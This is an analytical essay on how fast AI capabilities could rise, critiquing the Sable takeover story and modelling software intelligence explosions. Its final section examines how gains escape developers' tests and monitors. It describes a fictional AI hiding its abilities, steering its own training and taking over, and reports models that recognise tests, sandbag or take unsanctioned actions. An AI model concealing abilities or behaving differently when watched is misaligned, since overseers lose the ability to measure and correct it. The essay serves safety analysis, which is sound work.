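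It would also be cheap. Sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs is 3.2 million GPU-hours, which costs $6.4 million to $12.8 million at $2 to $4 an hour. One critic used the same hourly rates but put the price at roughly $3 million, in a discussion of *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the book by the LessWrong user Raemon. That figure is two to four times too low, but the critic's point still holds. If an AI could prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics for a few million dollars, it or its slightly weaker predecessors would probably be useful for many other things. The world around Galvanic should already look very different, but in the story it hardly does.

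### Which steps need the jump

Most of the story takes place after the first night and depends on Sable hiding what it is doing.

| Step | What it depends on | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| The sixteen-hour run | A sudden jump in capability | One night |
| The new way of thinking | A change that Galvanic's safeguards miss, with or without a gain in capability | The same night |
| Influence on later training | Concealment, and more skill than earlier models had | From the next day |
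| The spread | Concealment | Months |
| The disease | Concealment and laboratory work | Months or years |
| Superintelligence | A second jump, once people rely on Sable | Fast, but late |

A system that took two years to become as capable as Sable could carry out the middle steps just as well, if it kept its aims hidden during that time. The overnight jump makes hiding them easier because Galvanic has no time to find out what it has built. The jump also means that Sable doesn't have to deceive people about its abilities until it has become good at deception.

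Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made the middle of the story slow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes it as an especially slow scenario among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and gone almost directly from the first night to superintelligence. In the story as written, most of the first night's gain comes from a method that people invented and the number of machines they used, so it isn't an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Sable puts off runaway improvement of its own design until it has taken over much of the economy.

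Engineering the disease might take even longer than the book suggests. Collier wrote that the biologists she had consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do it without many rounds of real-world experiments, which take time to set up. If they are right, Sable would have to keep its laboratories secret for longer, and extra intelligence would be of limited help.

Alexander doubts that the story needs a disease. He expects companies to hand control of the economy to AI because it makes economic sense. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who believed people would be too sensible to do this. If companies do hand over control, the last jump would also matter less, since people would have given up most of their power before it happened.

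### Objections to parallel scaling

Alexander's main complaint is that parallel scaling, the breakthrough that starts the story, is a *deus ex machina*, a device that appears from nowhere to make the plot work. He thinks it replaces a world in which many competing AIs gradually improve over years with one in which a single AI turns from safe to dangerous at a specific moment. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate researchers on exactly this point. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a breakthrough is likely, they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to give their side an unfair advantage.

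Their supplement partly answers this. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they write that their argument does not require a qualitative gap between today's AI and superintelligence, though their best guess is that one exists. They point out that chimpanzee brains are similar to human brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. They also compare two nuclear chain reactions, in which each neutron produces either 0.98 or 1.02 more. After a hundred rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to 13% of its original size and the second has grown sevenfold.

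The chain reactions show that a small difference in a cause can make a huge difference to its effects, but they don't give us a reason to expect the cause itself to jump. An operator could raise the figure from 0.98 to 1.02 as slowly as they liked. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT, which both had almost no equals when they came out. These are better evidence that one developer can get ahead. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that others later caught up with ChatGPT, and a temporary lead in chatbots falls far short of Sable's lead.

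Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest other ways the story could have started, including one with no breakthrough. AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, people keep patching its faults, and things are mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, AIs become able to cut humanity out of the loop if they act together. Yudkowsky and Soares would need this version if parallel scaling turned out to be impossible, but they give it a few sentences, while Sable gets several chapters. A sceptic would ask why years of patching had left people so badly prepared. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they reply that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course, and that even a massive effort to secure the world probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence.

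The critic who estimated the cost of the run also estimated how unusual the story is. They placed it in the top 15% of possible futures for discontinuity, and *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write, in the top 35%. Sable is far more capable than Galvanic expects, no other AI does anything important, and the company seems to make no serious effort to measure what Sable can do before releasing a product based on it. The critic did not think catastrophe required a jump as large as Sable's, so the 15% estimate does not imply that catastrophe is unlikely. They expected a smoother path to be substantially less risky, but did not claim it would be safe.

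In a separate discussion, a defender of the book gave a similar number. They thought critics could fairly say the story was at roughly the 80th percentile of weirdness, given current trends, but that this was very different from calling it magic. Weirdness isn't quite the same as discontinuity, but the two sides seem to disagree more about how much the jump matters than about how likely it is.

### Lumps and stages

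A smooth trend can consist of uneven steps. If thirty-five small inventions each improve a system by 2%, they double its performance, and a graph of the process looks like a gentle curve. One large invention could double it in a day. In the discussion under Raemon's post, a defender of the story argued that parallel scaling is an ordinary invention of the larger kind, like chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. AI companies often at least double the scale of a new technique once it has worked in a small test, and a few such increases might improve the system more than they improve its safeguards.

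The critic accepted most of this, but expected people to discover a poor version of parallel scaling before a very good one. This is Christiano's argument for slow takeoff, applied to a single technique. Researchers would also need to tune the method and learn how it behaved before using it on a large scale. All this would make a large, unnoticed jump less likely, though the advance could still be fast or dangerous.

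The defender also pointed out that the book gives no date for the story. If it happened ten years from now, Sable's jump might be no larger than expected from the trend at that point. This isn't a very good defence of the story as written, since Yudkowsky and Soares explain in their supplement that they set it as early as they could to make it easier to write.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower objection in a footnote to *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). (His main disagreement with the book is about what people could do with the time before superintelligence.) He thought engineers would add machines in stages, if only for practical reasons, though he did not think it hugely unrealistic for parallel scaling to improve an AI as quickly as it does in the story. Raemon agrees that Galvanic would try Sable on fewer machines first, but expects each increase to be large.

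Scaling up in stages would cost little. Suppose Galvanic began with 200 GPUs and ran each test for sixteen hours. If it used ten times as many GPUs each night as the night before, it would reach 200,000 on the fourth night. If it only doubled the number each night, it would need about ten extra nights, and the smaller runs together would use about as much computing power as the final one. Doubling would therefore bring the total cost to between $13 million and $26 million.

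Testing Sable each time the number of GPUs doubles might still fail to reveal a problem. A commenter on Shlegeris's review asked how anyone could be confident that doubling was cautious enough, and imagined that worrying behaviour first appears at 40,000 GPUs. A company that goes straight from 20,000 to 200,000 would never see Sable at the stage when it behaves badly but can't yet hide it. Doubling from 200 gives a test at 51,200, which would reveal the problem if Sable learned to hide it at 80,000, but not if it learned at 50,000. Small steps help only if bad behaviour appears well before the ability to hide it, and if people look carefully after each step. The commenter recalled that an early version of OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game, ran for a week without much supervision before people discovered how well it had done.

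Shlegeris doubted that stages would have saved anyone in the story, because he expects the company, Galvanic, to be careless. But in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they put Galvanic at the more paranoid end of the spectrum so that readers would not blame the disaster on a reckless company. Shlegeris replied in effect that a team of ten could take precautions that Galvanic neglects. If he is right, the jump goes unnoticed partly because Galvanic doesn't look for it, and a more careful company might have noticed the same jump in time.

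### Whether Sable wakes up overnight

Collier's objection was more about Sable's mind than about the machinery. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. The book encourages this reading by describing the start of Galvanic's run with the line "A new sort of mind begins to think."

A defender replied that Sable's thoughts were not new. The book says that AI models had been thinking about ways to avoid retraining since 2024. Earlier versions of Sable had probably wanted to learn new skills too, but weren't clever enough to do much about it. The defender argued that any gradual story must include a first time that such a plan succeeds. Collier answered that a model that suggests ways to improve itself when asked is very different from one that sets out to improve itself during training. The defender granted that Sable's ability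 to steer its own training was new, though its desire to do so was not.

Collier also wrote that Sable develops the habit of thinking in vectors, when Galvanic built it that way. Another commenter thought this mistake was easy to repair. Sable does develop a new way of thinking during the night, which makes it more capable and makes the safeguards fail at the same time. In a more gradual story, those two changes might not have coincided.

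But the same commenter thought that the safeguards could have failed without any gain in capability. A humourless overseer might understand an earnest model perfectly well. If the model then started using sarcasm, the overseer might not notice that its words now meant something else, even though the model was no better at maths or planning than the day before. A system that had gained its other abilities slowly could become hard to supervise in this way. For the story to work, Sable must become very capable and its safeguards must fail, but these don't have to happen on the same night.

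Collier had a stronger argument. She asked why, if Sable merely does more of what earlier models did, the people who studied those models wouldn't have learned something useful about how to contain it. The defender answered that safeguards have often failed in new conditions. In one of the book's examples, companies did safety training in English that didn't work reliably in Portuguese. Collier replied that other safeguards had worked well, and that companies could have prevented many of the failures with a little effort.

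Past failures are a good reason to expect more of them, particularly from companies in a hurry, but they don't show that every future safeguard will fail. Collier read the book as making the stronger claim that any method of control stops working once an AI passes some level of intelligence. The defender agreed that the book makes this claim and thought the arguments for it were strong. But an AI could pass such a level slowly, so this part of the dispute is about whether the level exists and what people can learn before an AI reaches it.

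### The story without parallel scaling

AI in Context made a version of the story that leaves out the breakthrough. In its video, Sable has no parallel scaling, thinks in tokens (the words and parts of words that current language models use), and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind. It also adjusts its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while the book's Sable influences its later training indirectly. AI in Context made some of these changes only to fit the story into forty minutes, and others to make Sable more like existing AI and to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major change in how AI works.

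The plot still works without parallel scaling, which suggests that Alexander was right to call it an extra assumption and that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need it. An ordinary language model that was capable enough could still escape, spread and make people dependent on it. But a sudden jump would still be possible, because a model that retrains itself might improve a great deal in one night, even if its design is familiar.

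The takeover also becomes harder for Sable in some ways. People can read a chain of thought written in words much more easily than one made of vectors, though a model might still write misleading things or use words in unexpected ways. Separate copies have to communicate, which gives people more chances to notice them, and the copies might disagree. Collier asked why the book's copies of Sable stay loyal to one another throughout the takeover, and their loyalty needs more explanation when they don't share a mind. The retelling therefore relies less on assumptions about future technology but more on assumptions about how well Sable can hide and cooperate.

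### The proof that Sable keeps to itself

One of the problems Galvanic gives Sable is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that remains one of the greatest open questions in mathematics. Sable could prove it, but solves a few easier problems instead because a proof would attract too much attention. The critic in the discussion under Raemon's post saw this as one of the clearest signs of discontinuity. Galvanic's engineers are impressed by some modest theorems, unaware that their AI could comfortably prove the hypothesis. For them to underestimate Sable that much, it must have improved very suddenly, or each generation of AI must have hidden a little more than the last.

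In the real world, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and published the proof. The book treats this ability as a sign of hidden, world-threatening intelligence, but AI showed it in public while people were still in control. The critic had allowed for this, noting that an AI might be much better at mathematics than at other things. An AI could prove the hypothesis without being able to run a secret laboratory or deceive a government.

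The published proof is weaker evidence about whether AI systems hide what they can do. If a system had found a proof and concealed it, the public record would look the same. But it would be harder to hide a proof the way Sable did. Galvanic's engineers had no reason to expect a proof, so they didn't wonder why they hadn't got one. Developers who know that an earlier model could prove the Riemann hypothesis would have good reason to be suspicious of a stronger model that couldn't.

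## How fast AI capabilities could rise

In the Sable story, parallel scaling gives the AI enough capability to take control after one night of computing. Without a technique like that, how fast an AI improves depends on what it has to wait for. It might find a better way of reasoning in an hour and start using it at once, but a new model can take months to train, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI could gain enough capability to take control within hours only if nearly all of that gain came from improvements that don't involve a long wait.

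### What a gain within hours would require

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists four assumptions behind a rapid gain in capability. The AI must be much better at computer science than its builders. It must be able to make large gains with computing power it already has or can quickly rent, and to keep reinvesting those gains until it is far better than people at solving problems. It must also have a quick way to turn that ability into physical power. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build tiny machines. Even in this example, the AI would have to wait for the proteins, because the faster laboratories took seventy-two hours to fill an order.

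Yudkowsky wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He leaned towards the fast end partly because of compound growth. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the owner reinvests the gains, which is far more than one that grows 100-fold in a year. An AI would therefore have good reason to look for small improvements to its own code before waiting for better chips. It could continue only while such improvements remained, and Yudkowsky accepts that they would run out at some point.

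He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. In the first man-made reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. With the same *k* but no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two reactions with the same gain per cycle can therefore differ in speed by a factor of 1,200. Likewise, a large gain from each round of AI self-improvement produces a takeoff within hours only if the rounds are very short.

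Yudkowsky's main evidence that the gains would be large comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the fossil record does not suggest that each improvement in our ancestors' intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. If natural selection, which has no foresight, could keep finding better designs at a steady pace, researchers who become more intelligent as they work should find them at an increasing pace. This is a reasonable argument against steeply diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how long each round of improvement would take, because evolution was not limited by training time or shared computing power.

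### The feedback loop in software

Researchers who expect a takeoff within months are usually thinking of a *software intelligence explosion*. In this version of Good's idea, AI takes over the work of improving AI software, and better software lets the same chips do more research. This loop doesn't need new chips, so it could run much faster than one that does.

A simple model shows how its speed depends on diminishing returns. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that anyone has ever done on it. Cumulative effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software to double once more, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, the last doubling also made the researchers twice as productive. The time for each doubling, compared with the one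 before, is therefore:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes three months.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | About 256 years |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1, 0.75 | About 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research, because the work gets harder faster than the researchers improve. When r is exactly 1, progress is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is what people usually mean by an explosion.

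With r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 10.2 months. Real software has some maximum efficiency, so the doublings would eventually stop. If that limit were far enough away, large gains would eventually come within hours. After fourteen doublings, all the rest would fit into about 58 hours. But by then software would already be 16,000 times as efficient as at the start, after ten months of accelerating progress.

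A higher r would not shorten this by much. Each doubling of software only doubles the speed of research, so each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the whole series takes at least six months, however large r is. In this model, a takeoff could finish within a day only if the first doubling took less than twelve hours, so research would have to be extremely fast before the explosion began.

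### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is that AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. AI developers test most new ideas with experiments, many of which need a lot of computing power. If software became a thousand times as efficient and developers used all of the gain to run more AI researchers, each researcher would have a thousandth of the chips to experiment on. Suppose a tenth of the time spent on each improvement goes to waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. Even infinitely fast thinkers could then make the whole process only ten times as fast.

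In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, ten doublings would take at least two and a half years, even with r = 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that there may be ways around both problems. Developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. They can also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools. These shortcuts make an explosion within months more plausible. They would have to be extremely effective to shorten the process to hours, because even one-week training runs allow only about four rounds a month.

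Other omissions make the model underestimate how fast capabilities could rise. It assumes that developers get no new chips, though they buy more every year. It also assumes that better software only adds more researchers of the same quality. If better software also makes researchers cleverer, doubling its efficiency might more than double the speed of research, and the six-month minimum would no longer hold. This could matter a great deal, because people with similar brains and educations can differ enormously in how much they discover.

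The model also measures efficiency rather than power. A thousand-fold gain in efficiency might mean a thousand times as many copies of a competent programmer, or one system with abilities that no person has. These two outcomes would not be equally capable of taking over the world.

### Estimates of a takeoff within months

Eth and Davidson found some evidence that r is high enough for an explosion, since past research effort has improved AI algorithms quickly enough that the feedback might outweigh diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In the simple model above, r = 1.2 gives ten doublings in about 19 months, roughly twice as long as r = 2. The lowest value, 0.4, gives no explosion.

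Davidson and Houlden also allowed for uncertainty about how much AI would initially speed up research and how far software could improve. They thought there was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

Their estimate of the limits of software was the weakest part of the model. Davidson asked people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become, had others review the answers, and called the results especially speculative. When a critic objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more probable. So by his own account, the 20% figure could be too low.

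The philosopher William MacAskill gave similar figures in 2025, in an exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in one year, measured at 2025 rates. He gave a 10% to 20% chance of much larger explosions and said he could easily change his mind. About four years separated GPT-2, which wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, from GPT-4, which could answer difficult questions about law and science. On MacAskill's best guess, AI could make an advance of about that size within a year.

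A gain like that could well be decisive if it began with AI that already matched the best human researchers, but twelve months is far longer than one night. These estimates don't rule out a decisive gain within hours, but most of their probability is on months or longer. MacAskill's 10% to 20% covers every explosion much larger than his best guess. Many of those would still take months, so the probability of a takeoff within hours should be lower.

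### Growth over several years

A takeoff that lasts years needs much weaker assumptions. It could happen even if r were below 1 and the software loop fizzled out, as long as people kept building chips and AI kept doing more of the world's research.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the case for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing by about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the trends continue for a year after AI matches the research effort of all humans, the combined research effort of humans and AI will grow about thirteenfold in that year. They conclude that a century's worth of technological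 progress would probably happen in less than ten years.

The trends could slow before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before running into power shortages and other limits. They assume algorithms would become 1,000 times as efficient over the same period. Together, these gains would multiply *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by ten million. Over a decade, that is about fivefold growth a year, compared with more than tenfold when they wrote. Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, but drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow, expensive experiments.

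More research effort does not guarantee proportional progress, since easy discoveries tend to come first. But capabilities could still rise quickly even if AI research effort grew more slowly than expected. If it only tripled each year after matching human effort, it would be 81 times the human total four years later.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that could continue if software improvement stalled: AI designing better chips, and AI automating the whole process of making them, including the factories. These loops would probably start more gradually than a software explosion, but they could become very fast later. They would also spread power more widely, because a loop that includes chip production would involve many industries and countries, while a software explosion could happen inside one company.

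Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) makes an even weaker assumption. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press report, the paper argues that superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever became cleverer than a person. If developers could run a thousand human-level AIs at first, and that number grew tenfold each year, they would have 100 million after five years. If these AIs shared what they learned and thought a hundred times as fast as people, they might together count as superintelligent. The paper also discusses six obstacles. Coordination would probably be a serious one, since 100 million people do not automatically make a good research team. But the growth in this scenario is entirely gradual and requires no surprising discovery.

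### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

All these estimates start from roughly the present kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that large language models would never become superintelligent, but that someone would eventually discover a different kind of AI that could. He expected it to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, and to need so little computing power that a small team could build it. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagreed with him about language models.

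Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses more or less one learning method throughout. The design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it changed little between our ancestors and us. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found yet. Once they find it, he expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train and run an AI as capable and fast as a person. Companies already own huge numbers of more powerful chips, so the new AI could spread to them at once.

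In this argument, the sudden gain comes from an idea that makes existing chips far more useful, so no intelligence explosion is required. But AI could shorten the last stage. In an interview, Byrnes estimated that getting from the first rough version to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of work. Ten people would need three years. A thousand AI copies working at human speed could do it in eleven days if they could divide the work perfectly.

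Critics have disputed most steps of the argument. One commenter pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. This counts against Byrnes's figure, though a computer might not need to copy every connection. Another commenter estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations over a lifetime, and that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. By that estimate, many companies could afford to train a brain-like AI if they knew how, even if Byrnes is wrong about the graphics card.

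Christiano's argument for slow takeoff also applies to the new AI. Somebody would probably build a clumsy version first, which would give people some time to react. Byrnes agrees that very profitable inventions rarely arrive suddenly when people could have made them years earlier. His counterexamples, which include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but a suitcase with wheels was only somewhat better than one without.

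Byrnes also argued that language models learn mainly by imitating people, so they have a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge. This argument has become weaker because developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond anything people had written down. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Byrnes's own test was whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help.

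Even if Byrnes is right and superintelligence appears within days, one critic argued, the AI would still depend on human infrastructure. It would need electricity, spare parts and factories, which depend on long supply chains that would collapse if it killed or disabled the people who run them. The critic expected power grids to fail within days, but thought technology that could replace human industry would take at least a year of experiments to develop. In the meantime, the AI would have to work through people.

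Byrnes answered with a deliberately extreme case. If everyone died at once, he thought, one AI with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could rebuild industry by scavenging. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI could take its time. The critic had in mind an AI that depended on the grid, and granted that one with its own solar power could recover, though painfully and slowly. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how an AI would reach that position. The critic's point makes a takeover within days much harder, because an AI can become superintelligent faster than it can become independent of people. But it doesn't make the AI safe, since people might supply what it needs for years without knowing its goals.

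### How often progress jumps

Large jumps happen in technology. In 2020 AI Impacts reported on 37 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a new type of superconductor in 1987. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it was looking for jumps, so ten events in 37 trends is not a fair estimate of how common jumps are. The study is better evidence that jumps are possible than that the next one will be in AI.

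The jumps also had different causes. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was on the list because its builders decided to build a much larger ship than anyone else had. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy. A company that spent far more than its rivals on one training run would resemble the shipbuilders. Byrnes expects something more like the discovery of nuclear energy.

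For a while, language models seemed to provide evidence of jumps in AI itself. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, such as multi-digit arithmetic, which smaller models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. The score rises sharply even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. The dispute had little bearing on a takeoff within hours, since both groups were comparing models of different sizes, not watching a single model gain an ability overnight.

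Progress has been fairly smooth on the best-known current measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about four months. The length grows about 3.3 times a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Progress has accelerated considerably, but through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

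A jump as large as those AI Impacts looked for would be obvious on this measure. In early 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a person about an hour. A model ten years ahead of the seven-month trend would have been able to do tasks that take a person about seventy working years, and no model has made a jump close to that size.

The task lengths METR reports are much shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time, and models do worse on messy tasks that resemble ordinary work. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the longer tasks are becoming more expensive per hour, so part of the trend may come from spending more on each attempt. These problems mostly affect how to interpret a given length. More seriously, the trend comes from years when people did most of the AI research, so it is good evidence against frequent jumps under those conditions but weaker evidence about what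 will happen when AI does the research itself.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for companies to start checking whether it was speeding up its own development. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

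The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to describe things differently. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, meaning that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that the lab released four versions of Gemini 4 in the five weeks from 13 October, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

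The two statements may both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work while only keeping progress on its earlier course. This would fit an r below 1, or a process in which people are still the bottleneck. Four releases in five weeks don't settle whether improvement has sped up, because the versions differed partly in how they traded speed against depth, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The two statements are harder to reconcile for Argon, whose unusually high score the company had attributed to computing power and investment.

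Neither statement describes the loop in the simple model, where AI does all the research. As long as people contribute to 88% of code changes, their working hours limit the speed of the whole process. If AI took over that work and r were well above 1, the company's index should start to rise faster over a few months. Google DeepMind had seen no such change by October, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not include a later reading.

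## How a gain could go unnoticed by developers

Google DeepMind could report that its progress had not sped up because it keeps an index of AI capability and checks it. People get no such information about a gain that nobody measures. A dangerous gain can escape a response in four ways:

- It happens between one test and the next.
- Nobody tests the ability in question.
- The system does worse in tests than it could, or behaves better in them than it does elsewhere.
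- People see the signs and carry on.

A gain has to be fast to go unnoticed between two tests, but the other three ways a gain can go unnoticed can happen over years. In the Sable story, Galvanic misses the overnight jump because it runs no test that night, and it misses much of what follows because Sable conceals it.

### What developers measure, and when

Before a large training run, developers can only test smaller models and extrapolate. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) describes doing this after a serious incident that summer, when it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. During training, automated monitors can read a model's chain of thought and flag worrying reasoning. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its most advanced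 training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents.

After training, developers test a model for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out the most the model can do. They publish many of the results in a *system card*, a document about a model's abilities and known problems. Anthropic publishes one with each new model and a broader risk report every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

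Reports at that interval can keep up with the recent pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three months and almost triples in six. The reports would be much less useful in a software intelligence explosion. In the simple model with r = 2, where the first doubling takes three months, software efficiency doubles in the first quarter, triples in the second, and grows twelvefold in the third. Developers can test far more often than they publish, and could run automated tests every day, but daily tests would still miss a gain that took a few hours.

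A timetable based on releases also leaves out models that a company never releases. An internal research model was responsible for most of the 2026 incident at OpenAI. Companies can cover such models in other reports. Anthropic did something similar in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily while only certain customers had access.

### What a test can rule out

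A model that completes a hard task without cheating has the ability to do it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might succeed with better tools or more time, it might not be trying, or the task might be impossible. ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's hacking tests, has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before July 2026. Some of those 198 turned out to be impossible, so a stronger model would have failed them too.

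Tests of behaviour can also miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but if customers give the model a million tasks, it will happen about a hundred times. Common behaviour is much easier to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the problem about 90% of the time.

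If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 0.3% of cases. But this holds only for cases like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Models that recognise tests

In an experiment for *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic told Claude to work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. The comparison groups runs by what Claude concluded, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the result. Still, the result gives developers good reason to doubt that good behaviour in an obvious test will continue outside it.

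Anthropic has sometimes distrusted its own results for this reason. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests built on three extreme scenarios. The model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also knew this when it didn't say so. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it didn't trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

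Anthropic was more confident about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally making it more compliant. But Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it had also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments. Such evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on a staged scenario the model might recognise.

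Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing without these safeguards was still worthwhile, because developers and people who steal a model might use it without them.

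A model that behaves well because it recognises a test hides its inclinations. It could also hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging is closer to an unnoticed jump, because a developer could underestimate a model's abilities for months and then see them all at once. The evidence from recent models is mostly reassuring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found no sandbagging, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 responses.

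Monitors can only find sandbagging that leaves a trace, such as reasoning about whether to hold back. Anthropic's case therefore also relies on its judgement that Mythos Preview was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. That judgement is itself partly based on tests, so it would become less reliable as models got better at deceiving testers. It is more convincing if progress is gradual, because earlier models would probably have tried to hold back before they could do it well.

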